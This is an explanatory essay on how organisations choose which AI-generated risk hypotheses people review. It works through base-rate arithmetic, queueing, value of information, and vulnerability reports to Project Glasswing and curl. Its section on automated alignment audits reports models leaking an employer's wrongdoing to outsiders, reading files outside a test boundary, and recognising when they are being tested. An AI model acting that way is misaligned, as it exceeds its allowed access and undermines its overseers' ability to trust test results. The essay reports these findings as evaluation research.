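# Selecting AI-generated risk hypotheses when human attention is limited

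## Risk hypotheses, reviewers and the arithmetic of selection

Hospitals, armies, software companies and governments keep lists of what might go wrong. People used to write most of those lists by hand, which kept them short. AI systems can now produce thousands of them, and someone has to decide which entries a person will read. Selecting AI-generated risk hypotheses is the problem of making that choice well. Work on it draws on statistics, decision theory, computer security and the psychology of how people use advice from machines.

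A risk hypothesis is a specific claim that something harmful is happening, exists or could happen. It may be a security alert ("someone is copying files off this server"), a reported flaw ("this function lets a stranger read other users' passwords") or a scenario ("a blockade of this strait would halt chip production within a month"). People can check the alert in minutes and may never be able to check the scenario, but someone has to spend time on each claim before anyone knows how useful it is.

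A generator produces risk hypotheses, and a selector decides which of them people see. The selector may be a rule, a score, an AI model, a person or some combination. Reviewers are the people who examine the selected hypotheses and judge whether each risk is real. Decision-makers then act, for example by patching the code or delaying a product. In a small team the reviewer and the decision-maker may be the same person, and a single AI model can be both generator and selector. Everything the selector does not pass on forms the discard pile, which nobody reads in most organisations. The review budget is the number of hypotheses reviewers can examine in a period, or the hours they can spend examining them.

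In a 1971 essay excerpted by the blog Conversable Economist (2015), the economist Herbert Simon described the scarcity behind that budget. Information uses up attention as rabbits use up lettuce, he argued, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Because most of the cost of information falls on the recipient, Simon advised friends to include their reading time when working out what their newspaper cost them.

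Simon proposed a design test based on this: a new computer or department reduces the load on the rest of an organisation only if it absorbs more of the information that others used to receive than it puts out. A generator of risk hypotheses fails this test on its own, because it puts out claims that nobody was receiving before. Whether it helps depends on the selector attached to it. However, the essay is an argument about design rather than a measurement, and attention may not be the scarce resource everywhere. Programmers who receive large numbers of reports of AI-found software flaws may run out of time to fix the flaws before they run out of time to read about them.

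### Filtering, ranking and triage

In everyday speech, people often conflate three jobs that selectors do: filtering, ranking and triage. A filter accepts or rejects each hypothesis separately, so it doesn't limit how many are accepted. A ranking puts the hypotheses in order but doesn't set where the reader should stop. Triage sorts hypotheses by how urgently they need scarce attention and decides which get none. For example, it might send five to a reviewer tonight, hold forty until Monday and discard the rest.

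Ideally, a selector would rank or triage hypotheses by value of information, the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. A true report about a server that the company will switch off tomorrow has almost no value in this sense, because nobody would do anything differently. A selector cannot observe this value directly, so it uses a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what its users want. Severity ratings and an AI model's stated confidence that a claim is true are both proxies.

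Reviewers can also make errors through automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to miss what the machine does not flag, even when contrary evidence is available. A reviewer who shares the selector's mistakes in this way cannot correct them.

### What generators produce

In scenario planning, a group works out how a situation might unfold and what would influence the outcome. This usually takes facilitated workshops and a lot of expert time. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026), a set of proposals for near-term AI tools, includes a platform that would automate this process. The user describes a situation and a proposed action. The system works out missing details with the user, identifies the main actors and forces, and simulates what happens next. Language models make each actor's decisions, and a "game master" system judges the consequences. The platform repeats the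 simulation hundreds of times and automatically analyzes the runs for patterns. It then gives the user the likelihoods of the main outcomes, the turning points, and a way to ask what would have happened if events had gone differently.

Each run of such a platform produces a story containing risk hypotheses, but the user doesn't have to read any of the stories. The analysis step therefore selects which hypotheses the user sees, so how it summarises the runs matters a great deal for risk. A summary ordered by frequency would put a disaster that occurs in two of 300 runs at the bottom. Forethought proposes a search that flags improbable, high-impact scenarios and places where a small change could greatly alter the outcome, but lists it as a desirable extra.

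The quality of this output would also stay unknown for a long time, because a scenario set in 2030 cannot be checked until 2030. Forethought considers running the system on past events, testing it for consistency and comparing it with expert judgement instead, but accepts that none of these fully settles whether the runs capture real dynamics or are only coherent stories. It describes the general difficulty when discussing a related tool for analysing political motives: "Generating plausible theories is easy; knowing which is correct is hard." A systematic bias in the game master would spread to everything after it.

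Automated alignment audits are already in regular use. An alignment audit tests whether an AI model behaves as its developers intend, or whether it deceives people, helps with crimes or works around its restrictions. The AI company Anthropic released Petri, a tool for these audits, in October 2025, arguing that models can behave in far more ways than researchers can test by hand. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description in ordinary language of the situation to explore. One AI model, the auditor, uses it to invent a user and a setting, then holds a long conversation with the model under test, the target. The auditor can fake the results of software tools and rewind the conversation to try another approach. A third model, the judge, scores the transcripts, and people read the highest-scoring ones.

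Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that development moved to an independent nonprofit in May 2026, when the third version was released. According to Meridian Labs' documentation, *Inspect Petri*, this version includes more than 170 seed instructions, each of which can produce a conversation of up to 30 turns. The judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 on 38 dimensions and justifies each score in writing, so one default run on one model can produce about 6,500 scores.

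Anthropic's own audits are much larger. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model under two levels of safeguards, describes about 4,100 investigation sessions per model, starting from some 2,100 mostly handwritten scenarios. The judge scores nearly every transcript on several dozen dimensions regardless of subject, so even a conversation about personal finance gets a score for political propaganda. That comes to more than 100,000 scores for each model. Anthropic cautions that the absolute values are often hard to interpret and that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models. Someone with time to read fifty transcripts has to decide whether a 7 for fraud should come ahead of a 6 for tampering with safeguards, and separate scales give no basis for that decision.

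Testing a hypothesis with Petri takes minutes of a person's time, but interpreting the result often takes more than reading the transcript. In the first public trial of Petri, on 14 models with 111 seed instructions, Anthropic saw several models leak information about a fictional employer's apparent wrongdoing to outsiders. To understand why, its researchers had to rerun the scenario, changing one factor at a time. They found that the leaks depended heavily on how much freedom the model's instructions gave it and on whether the organisation's leaders were complicit. Some models even tried to report plainly harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the ocean.

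Audits also miss things, and a selector cannot recover them because it works only on what the generator has produced. During outside testing of Fable 5.1, the model read files beyond the boundary of its test environment in one of thousands of trials. If a behaviour appears in one session in 10,000, an audit of 4,100 sessions has about a two-in-three chance of missing it. Anthropic regards such rarity as an inherent limit of behavioural tests. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum writer cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, which show that 43% of its audit transcripts scored 6 or higher for evaluation awareness. On Anthropic's scale, that means signs inside the model that it took the situation for a test and let this shape a real choice.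 cheema complains that Anthropic offers little estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour or in which direction. This uncertainty makes good behaviour in a transcript weaker evidence of how the model behaves outside tests.

### A good filter at a low base rate

Suppose a generator has produced 10,000 risk hypotheses, of which 20 are real and matter. The base rate is the share of all hypotheses that are real and matter, before any selection; here it is 0.2%. The selector is a filter that is right 95% of the time on both kinds, so it passes 95% of the real hypotheses and stops 95% of the false ones. In round numbers:

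| | Real | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed to reviewers | 19 | 499 | 518 |
| Discard pile | 1 | 9,481 | 9,482 |
| All hypotheses | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of real hypotheses that the selector picks out, and here it is an excellent 95%. Precision is the share of selected hypotheses that turn out to be real: 19 out of 518, or 3.7%. Many people who hear that a filter is 95% accurate expect 95% of what it passes to be real, and they are wrong by a factor of about 26. The filter makes mistakes on only a small share of the false hypotheses, but there are 499 false hypotheses for every real one, so its mistakes swamp its successes. Writing *b* for the base rate, *t* for the share of real hypotheses that the filter passes and *f* for the share of false ones that it passes:

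precision = *bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*) = (0.002 × 0.95) / (0.002 × 0.95 + 0.998 × 0.05) ≈ 0.037

Statisticians call neglecting *b* the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* brought it to the attention of computer-security researchers in 2000, starting with a medical example. If a test is 99% accurate for both the sick and the healthy, and one person in 10,000 has the disease, a patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

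Axelsson then imagined a small computer network that logs a million records a day, about 20 of them left by intruders. Even if a detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one innocent record in 100,000, only two-thirds of its alarms are correct. If it raises a false alarm on one innocent record in 1,000, about 2% are correct. The share of correct alarms depends much more on the false alarm rate than on how many intrusions the detector catches.

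The same holds for the 10,000 hypotheses. If the filter passed all 20 real ones and the same number of false ones as before, precision would rise from 3.7% to 3.9%. To reach 50% precision at the original 95% recall, the filter would have to reject about 99.8% of the false hypotheses.

### Why the ranking problem remains

If the reviewers can read only 50 hypotheses and pick them at random from the 518 that passed the filter, they can expect to find 1.8 real ones, and about one time in seven they will find none. Without the filter, 50 random picks from all 10,000 would turn up 0.1 real ones on average. The filter therefore makes each hour of reading about 18 times as productive, but about 17 of the 19 real hypotheses that passed it still go unread.

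Recall within budget captures this failure. It is the share of real hypotheses found before the review budget, or a fixed allowance of false alarms, is used up. In the example it is about 9%, while plain recall is 95%. An organisation that reported only plain recall would describe its filter accurately but would not reveal that its reviewers missed about nine in ten real dangers.

Running the generator for longer does not help by itself. With ten times as many hypotheses and the same base rate, the filter passes about 5,200, precision stays at 3.7% and the 50 picks still yield 1.8 real dangers on average. If the extra hypotheses are all false, because the generator had already found the 20 real dangers and moved on to weaker speculation, precision falls to 0.4% and the reviewers will usually find nothing. The generator then fails Simon's test, because it produces more output while the reviewers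 learn less.

A stricter filter could bring the passed set within the budget. To keep all 19 real hypotheses as well, it could pass no more than 31 of the 9,980 false ones, an error rate of 0.3% instead of the current 5%. In practice, people usually make a filter stricter by raising the score a hypothesis needs to pass, which tends to stop real hypotheses along with false ones. Reviewers do not see the rejected hypotheses, so a discarded real risk looks the same to them as no risk.

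The other way is to rank the 518 hypotheses before reviewers read them. With the same filter and the same reviewers, a perfect ranking would place all 19 real hypotheses in the first 50 and raise the yield from about two to 19. Placing only half of them there would still raise the yield about fivefold.

The filter's verdict can't be used to rank the 518 hypotheses that passed, because it was the same for all of them. The ranking has to use something finer, such as the score behind the verdict, evidence the filter didn't use, or an estimate of the harm if the hypothesis is true. Estimating harm matters because precision and recall count every real hypothesis equally, regardless of how serious it is. The 19 real ones may include a nuisance that someone would have fixed next week anyway and a fault that could kill people. A team that finds the nuisance first scores the same on both measures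 as a team that finds the fault first.

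## Whether human attention is the limiting factor

The choice of hypotheses matters most if people's time is what limits the response to risk. The argument that it does runs as follows:

1. Generating risk hypotheses has become cheap.
2. Checking one still takes scarce human time.
3. Acting on one needs a human decision.
4. Therefore, what the selector passes on largely determines what anyone acts on.

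The software flaws that AI systems found in 2026 are a good test of whether human attention is the limiting factor, because several organisations have published counts of the flaws they found, checked and repaired. Most of this evidence comes from open-source software, which anyone can read and small teams maintain, often unpaid. Each hypothesis is a claim that a program contains a vulnerability, which, unlike an ordinary bug, is a flaw that an attacker could exploit.

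For software, the first premise is well supported. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), an officer of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated that a popular project used to receive two or three bug reports a week. By March 2026, some were receiving hundreds at once.

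In a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, quoted an estimate from the security vendor Contrast Security, which put the price of an AI scan of a 1.8-million-line business application at $315. The scan produced 3,560 findings, and checking them would cost $128,000 if each took an engineer half an hour. That is about 9 cents to produce a finding and $36 to check it. The half hour is an assumption, but even at three minutes per finding, checking would cost about 40 times as much as the scan.

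### Project Glasswing as a funnel

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026, giving about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could look for flaws in important software. Anthropic was withholding the model from the public because of the risk of misuse. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from 22 May, gives counts for those open-source scans. By then, the model had produced 23,019 candidates and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. People, mostly at six outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of the 6,202. They judged 1,587 valid (90.6%) and confirmed 1,094 as high or critical (62.4%). Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 high or critical flaws, and they had patched 75 of them.

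The 530 include 175 that Anthropic passed on unchecked, relying on the model's own rating, because maintainers had asked for raw findings. The 530 are therefore not simply a subset of the 1,094. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws of the same severity. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down because a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average.

The model's severity rating largely determined which candidates people reviewed. The outside firms had reviewed about 1,900 candidates of all severities by then, so nearly all their effort went to the quarter that the model had rated highest. People had looked at very few of the 16,800 candidates rated lower.

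Anthropic also keeps a public dashboard covering every severity. The table compares the counts Anthropic (2026) published in May with those from November and gives the average weekly increase between them.

| | 22 May | 2 November | Increase per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | about 640 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 | about 190 |
| Confirmed valid | 1,726 | 6,009 | about 180 |
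| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | about 150 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | about 23 |

The weekly figures are rough because the November counts include other Claude models and exclude some reports that Anthropic had since removed as duplicates. But these changes are far too small to explain the gap between finding and reviewing. In its November update, Anthropic (2026) calls human triage and review "the rate limiting step".

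However, the same counts show a second shortage later in the process. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 reports had gone to maintainers through them. Some of the rest are duplicates, and Anthropic says that limited capacity is holding up many others. Anthropic had sent another 3,225 reports straight to maintainers without an independent check, which moves some of its backlog to them.

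In May, Anthropic could fairly say that most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers usually get before details become public. That explanation no longer holds. Even if all 629 patches had gone to the 1,596 findings reported by 22 May, about 60% of those findings would still have been unpatched more than five months later. This share is approximate because Anthropic may have missed some patches and later removed some early reports.

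### What critics of the figures dispute

VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, has followed the project closely and sceptically. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), it points out that only 217 findings were marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. This was 15 more than in September, while the number of candidates had risen by nearly 12,000.

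KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, checked these figures against the dashboard and found that they use two different measures. The 217 are ledger entries marked "fixed", while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch. VulnCheck's earlier post, Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), put the broader count at 421 in September, so maintainers had patched about 208 more flaws by November. That is many more than 15, but still far fewer than the 12,000 new candidates.

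VulnCheck also noticed that ledger duplicates had jumped from two to 1,670. This suggests that Anthropic had been sending maintainers the same flaw more than once, which wasted the time it was trying to save. VulnCheck took the jump as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws first, but the glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a ledger duplicate as a repeat of another of Anthropic's own findings.

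The criticism of Anthropic's accuracy figure is stronger. The firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed, but they reviewed only 17% of the total, mostly those the model rated serious. The rate may be lower for the rest. The 94.2% also includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers will never fix.

Another possible explanation for the low number of patches is that maintainers have enough time but the flaws aren't worth fixing. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic and knew of real attacks using only two of them. The VulnCheck figure is weak evidence because Anthropic keeps details private while maintainers work on a repair. If a report sits untouched because it describes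 something trivial, the project needs a better way to select reports more than it needs extra reviewers. Readers can distinguish the two explanations if a project publishes its verdict on every report, as curl does, but not from patch counts alone.

### What happened at curl

Stenberg estimates that curl runs in 30 billion installations, including phones, cars and televisions. A handful of core maintainers look after it. The project used to pay outsiders who reported real vulnerabilities, and generative AI made it easy to apply for the money without doing the work. Stenberg's talk includes an example report in which the supposedly faulty function, the crash and the debugging session were all invented. *AI Tools for Open Source Maintainers in 2026* (Chan, 2026) says that curl received 20 AI-generated reports in the first 21 days of 2026, none of which described a real vulnerability. The project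 ended its six-year-old bounty on 1 February.

The vulnerability reports sent to curl became good around March. By May, according to *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026), the project was receiving more than one a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. The team had to verify each claim, judge its importance, write a patch, work out when the flaw had entered the code, write a public advisory and correspond with the reporter. Stenberg already worked 50-hour weeks and was now spending nearly all of that time on this work. In the summer the project stopped taking vulnerability reports for a month.

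Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead security for the programming language Go, at first thought the suspension went too far. *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) explains why Valsorda no longer thinks so. Valsorda argues that maintainers used to owe outside researchers a prompt reply because the researchers' insight was scarce. Now anyone can get similar findings from a language model, and the bottleneck is working out which are real. Strangers cannot help much with that, since a maintainer with no reason to trust the sender must check the report as carefully as any AI model's output. Valsorda suspects that attackers face the same bottleneck.

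On 26 October curl began asking people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, where anyone can help to assess them, but attackers can also read the reports before a fix is out. Ten days later Anthropic's scanning service, which the project had joined voluntarily, sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026) lists the maintainers' initial verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*: five low-severity vulnerabilities, 36 ordinary bugs, three reports of things that were not bugs, and one completely wrong report, which recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

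Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, which is close to the 94% that Anthropic's outside firms confirm. Yet only 11% identified a vulnerability, so whether the batch's precision is excellent or poor depends on whether ordinary bugs count. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of this batch, up from about 43% of curl's vulnerability reports earlier in 2026. Part of the rise came from curl adopting a stricter standard for what it calls a vulnerability.

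Both explanations for the low number of patches are therefore partly true. curl's maintainers were overloaded, and most of what Anthropic's scanner sent them did not deserve the urgency of a security report. Stenberg says that assessing a report takes hours to days and that higher-quality reports take longer, so better reports added to the load in one respect. The project also could not save time by ignoring trivial vulnerabilities, because if curl refuses to catalogue a genuine one, the reporter can appeal and someone else will catalogue it.

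### How a backlog grows

A little queueing theory explains why a team can cope for years and then be overwhelmed within months. Suppose reports arrive at random at an average of *a* per week, and one reviewer can handle an average of *c* per week, with the time for each varying at random. In the standard model of such a queue, as long as *a* is smaller than *c*, the average number of reports waiting or under review settles at *a*/(*c* − *a*). Dividing that by the arrival rate gives the average time that a report spends in the system:

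average time = 1 / (*c* − *a*)

If a reviewer can handle ten reports a week and five arrive each week, a report spends an average of 1.4 days in the system. The average rises to a week when nine arrive and to two weeks when 9.5 arrive. Increasing arrivals by only about 4% more, to 9.9, makes the average five times as long, or ten weeks.

Selection is therefore especially valuable to a team near its limit. If a filter removes one report in eleven, cutting arrivals from 9.9 to 9 a week, the average delay falls from ten weeks to one.

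When arrivals exceed capacity, the average wait keeps growing. With 12 reports a week and capacity for ten, the backlog grows by about two a week, or about 100 a year. Real waits can be longer than the formula predicts, because it assumes that reports arrive independently. A batch of 45 reports would take this reviewer four and a half weeks even if nothing else arrived.

The number of reports curl received had doubled in a year, and each one took longer to handle. The team had already spent more than half its available hours on reports in 2025, so it could keep up only by finding more hours, which Stenberg did.

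In June, Garrity (2026) estimated in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to send all its candidates to maintainers at its pace so far, assuming no new ones arrived. With about 640 candidates arriving each week and 190 getting an outside review, the queue never clears, and in the long run about seven in ten candidates get no review. A team in this position discards whatever it ranks lowest, whether or not it means to, so it does better to set its priorities openly, as the US vulnerability database now does.

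### Whether AI can do the checking

The second premise seems open to the objection that AI models could do the checking if people are too slow. A model can often show that a flaw exists by building a small program or input that triggers it. Stenberg says this used to be a difficult part of a researcher's work and now takes a prompt or two. In an internal test described by the security company Threatcop (2026), Microsoft's scanning system MDASH found all 21 vulnerabilities with no false alarms.

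The reply is right about one part of the check, because for many kinds of flaw a person no longer needs to confirm that the program really crashes. Of the 45 reports curl received from Anthropic, 41 described real problems, many with proofs attached, but the maintainers still had to decide whether each problem mattered. A proof shows that a certain sequence of commands breaks the program, but not that anyone would ever use that sequence or that an attacker would gain from it. Stenberg complains that AI models keep finding strange combinations of options that no real application would use.

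Judging this takes knowledge of how people use the program and what its developers promise. Models are still weak at it, and Stenberg notes that human reporters are too. But models may improve, since AI reports to curl went from worthless to mostly accurate in a few months. Garrity suspects that a prompt written by an expert in rating severity would already narrow the gap between models and maintainers.

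GitHub and its parent company Microsoft ran a pilot that combined AI scanning with human review. It turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 private reports for six open-source projects (Wolf and Cochran, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, 2026). A Taiwanese news report, *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (商傳媒, 2026), describes the steps. A Microsoft model scanned the code, and a GitHub team removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed each problem by hand and worked out a fix before anyone contacted the maintainers.

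The researchers spent about two days on each project. If all seven took part each time, that is most of one person's working day for every report sent. An ImageMagick maintainer said just reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour, and that the checked reports made the work much quicker. By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99.

The pilot shifted the work that requires scarce human attention from maintainers to paid staff, but did not eliminate it. Its results also cover only the reports that were sent. A high fix rate suggests good precision, but does not show how many real flaws were among the thousands of findings that the selection removed.

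### Whether the shortage is of attention or of repair

A maintainer of Netty, another project in the pilot, said that fixing flaws, rather than finding them, was now the bottleneck because it depends on maintainers' limited time. Microsoft's researchers had already done the assessing for Netty, so repair was the main work left. In Stenberg's experience at curl, by contrast, the team must assess each report itself, which takes hours to days, and the fix is usually quick once a flaw is confirmed.

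Programmes differ in how much repair work they include with their reports. The security firm Trail of Bits, which works with OpenAI to find and patch open-source bugs, includes proposed fixes with many of its reports. KIberblick's publisher runs its own small AI scanner and checks every finding before reporting it.

| Programme | Reports sent | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Project Glasswing (November) | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
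| Trail of Bits (August) | 2,036 | 466 | 23% |
| GitHub and Microsoft pilot (November) | 99 | 55 | 56% |
| KIberblick (November) | 120 | about 96 | 80% |

Maintainers fixed a much larger share of the reports in the two small batches, whose senders had checked every report, than in the two large ones. This fits the view that preparation helps but does not prove it, because the programmes worked with different projects over different periods, and GitHub chose its six projects from those it already funds. Trail of Bits also counts reports that it or the maintainers closed during triage.

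Firms repairing their own code have moved much faster than open-source maintainers. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for businesses, customers used one of its models to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities, or about 700 a week. Open-source maintainers have patched about 23 a week from Project Glasswing. Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to the fact that companies fix their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and a formal disclosure process. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports a similar effort inside Anthropic. Neither total includes a count of what remained unfixed, and "security issues" may include much smaller matters than vulnerabilities. Still, the contrast suggests that attention is scarce partly because volunteer projects can't quickly assign paid engineers to a backlog,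 as a company can.

If AI also writes the repairs, human attention can become the limiting factor again. Keith Hoodlet, co-author of research on AI-written security patches, discussed its results with Bressers (2026) in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*. With a failure rate like the one in that title, someone has to review each patch. Tim Saucer, who works on the data-processing project Apache DataFusion, describes the effect on reviewers in *That pure AI contribution is not contributing much* (2026). On one day in September, three people submitted AI-written code changes for the same problem, apparently with little or no human input. Reviewers' time had always been the project's main bottleneck, and Saucer now had to spend some of it finding out whether anyone had checked the code.

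The third premise, that action needs a human decision, holds partly because people have made it a rule. In an AI scanning scheme covered by TNW (2026), a person must review and approve every patch before anyone applies it. Organisations could relax such rules for minor repairs if AI patches became reliable, but the current failure rate is a good reason to keep them.

Even if the first three premises hold, the conclusion needs the word "largely" because some unselected flaws disappear anyway. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. A design change can also remove a whole class of flaws without anyone reading the individual reports. At curl, however, Stenberg estimates that a programming language that prevents memory errors would have avoided only 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities confirmed so far in 2026. Someone would still have had to notice the other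 67.

### Which human work is scarce at each stage

Finding candidate flaws takes little human work. The outside firms in Project Glasswing still spend time confirming that flaws exist, but AI is taking over this task faster than the other human tasks, because a working proof provides most of the evidence needed.

The scarcest skill at curl is judging whether a real flaw matters. An outside analyst can reproduce a crash without knowing the project, but usually needs the maintainers to say whether anyone relies on the part that crashed. The same maintainers then have to write and review the fix. Deciding that a true report is trivial takes time they could spend fixing serious flaws, so a selector that checks only whether claims are true can slow repairs.

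Getting fixes to users also takes human work. Only 14 of the 55 fixes in the GitHub and Microsoft pilot had reached an official release by mid-November. After a release, administrators must test and install the new version. Anthropic cautions that when it counts a flaw as patched, users may not have widely installed the patch.

Software claims are easy to check automatically because a computer can run the proof. People have to judge for themselves whether a blockade would plausibly halt chip production within a month, as well as whether that scenario matters. For scenarios like this, the shortage of human judgement therefore starts at the plausibility check, one stage earlier than for software.

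## The value of bringing a hypothesis to a decision-maker

An hour of a reviewer's time is worth only as much as it improves a decision. Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, turned this idea into a method in his 1966 paper *Information Value Theory*. His example is a construction company bidding for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. The company doesn't know what its rivals will bid or exactly what the work will cost. Howard asks how much it should pay someone who can reveal the lowest rival bid.

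Howard compares the profit the company can expect on average if it makes its best bid without the information to the profit it can expect if it learns the rival bid first and adjusts its own. The difference is the most the company should pay for the information. If it would submit the same bid whatever it learned, the two averages are equal and the information is worth nothing.

### Checking a threat before paying to prevent it

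The same method works for a threat. Suppose a threat has probability *p* of being real and, if real, would cause a loss *L*. A precaution that costs *c*, where *c* < *L*, would prevent the loss completely. Without more information, the decision-maker can buy the precaution or do nothing, which costs *pL* on average. A sensible decision-maker picks the cheaper option, so the expected cost is min(*c*, *pL*).

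Now suppose a reviewer can find out for certain whether the threat is real. The decision-maker then buys the precaution only when it is needed, which costs *pc* on average. The value of this perfect information is the saving:

value = min(*c*, *pL*) − *pc*

For example, a likely threat (*p* = 0.9) and an unlikely one (*p* = 0.05) might both have *L* = 100 and *c* = 5. For the likely threat, doing nothing would cost 90 on average, so the decision-maker takes the precaution. Checking first would save the precaution's cost of 5 only the 10% of the time that the threat isn't real, so the check is worth 0.5. For the unlikely threat, doing nothing and taking the precaution both cost 5 on average. A check reduces that to 0.25, so it is worth 4.75. Checking the unlikely threat is therefore worth nearly ten times as much, although its expected loss is 18 times smaller.

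The value of a check peaks at the break-even probability *c*/*L*, where taking the precaution and doing nothing have the same expected cost. The unlikely threat has exactly this probability, so 4.75 is the most a check can be worth with these costs. If *p* falls to 0.001, the value drops to about 0.1, because without a check the decision-maker would do nothing and nearly always be right.

Meteorologists have used this model for about a century. *Predictability and economic value* (Richardson) measures the value of weather forecasts by how far they bring a user's costs down from min(*c*, *pL*) towards *pc*, where *p* is how often the bad weather occurs. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), which presents a system for predicting extreme rain up to six hours ahead, uses the same two reference points. Richardson found that a five-day rain forecast gave users with a *c*/*L* of about 0.3 up to 40% of the benefit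 of a perfect forecast, but was useless to users whose ratio was above 0.6 or below 0.2. To work out what a check is worth, a selector therefore needs to know what the precaution would cost this particular decision-maker, as well as how likely and how severe the threat is.

Real checks are imperfect, which can make them worthless. Suppose the reviewer is right nine times in ten, whether or not the threat is real. If this reviewer dismisses the likely threat, there is still a 50% chance that it is real, and paying 5 to avoid an expected loss of 50 is still worthwhile. The decision-maker would buy the precaution after either verdict, so the check is worth nothing. For the unlikely threat, the same reviewer's verdict does change the decision, and the check is worth 3.8.

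*Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar distinction on 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong. The reviewer could check 144 answers. One ranking put the answers most likely to be wrong first. The other was also based on how serious each error was and how easily someone could correct it from the available evidence. With either ranking, about 143 of the answers checked were wrong, but only about 43 of those were correctable with the first ranking, compared with 102 with the second.

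This shows that two selectors with the same recall can differ greatly in how much they help. However, no people took part, and the test favoured the second ranking because both that ranking and the rules for what counted as correctable depended on the type of error. The second ranking also left more of the severe errors unread. It selected none of the answers that overstated the scope of their evidence, because those were hard to repair.

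### What happens to hypotheses nobody reads

Howard's formula assumes that the decision-maker already knows about the threat and will respond sensibly without a check. This is often untrue for a hypothesis in a discard pile. Listing a flaw among 16,800 unread candidates doesn't lead anyone to patch it. If an unread hypothesis gets no response, the expected loss from leaving it unread is *pL*, and showing it to someone who can check it is worth *pL* − *pc*.

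| | Likely threat (*p* = 0.9) | Unlikely threat (*p* = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss if nobody acts | 90 | 5 |
| Cost of the best response without a check | 5 | 5 |
| Average cost with a perfect check | 4.5 | 0.25 |
| Value if unread threats get the best response anyway | 0.5 | 4.75 |
| Value if unread threats get no response | 85.5 | 4.75 |

Changing what happens to unread hypotheses reverses the order. The likely threat is now worth 18 times as much as the unlikely one.

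Of the 85.5 gained by showing the likely threat, 85 comes from telling the decision-maker, who would buy the precaution at once, and only 0.5 comes from the check. Telling the decision-maker about the unlikely threat gains nothing by itself, and all of its 4.75 comes from the check. A one-line message is therefore enough for the likely threat, but the unlikely one is worth raising only if someone investigates it. A selector that assigns an hour of examination to each wastes most of the hour spent on the likely threat.

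An organisation's default response also affects which hypotheses deserve attention. If software automatically takes the precaution whenever *p* is above the break-even point, likely threats are already covered and reviewers can concentrate on the doubtful ones. If it takes the precaution for every hypothesis, reviewers do most good by checking the least likely ones, where the precaution costs 5 and gives almost no protection. Defaults like these suit minor, reversible precautions, such as asking someone to log in again, but not drastic ones, such as evacuating a city.

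### When to interrupt someone

Between prompt action and permanent neglect lies a common case: the user will read the message eventually, but perhaps too late. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, worked out when a computer should interrupt someone with a message instead of waiting. Their method, developed at Microsoft Research, weighs the cost of delay against the cost of interruption:

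net value of an alert = (loss per hour of delay × hours until the user would have looked anyway) − expected cost of interrupting

The system has to estimate all three quantities. It estimates urgency from features of the message, such as who sent it and whether it mentions a deadline. It judges how disruptive an interruption would be by estimating what the user is doing from their calendar, the time of day, their typing and the sound in the room.

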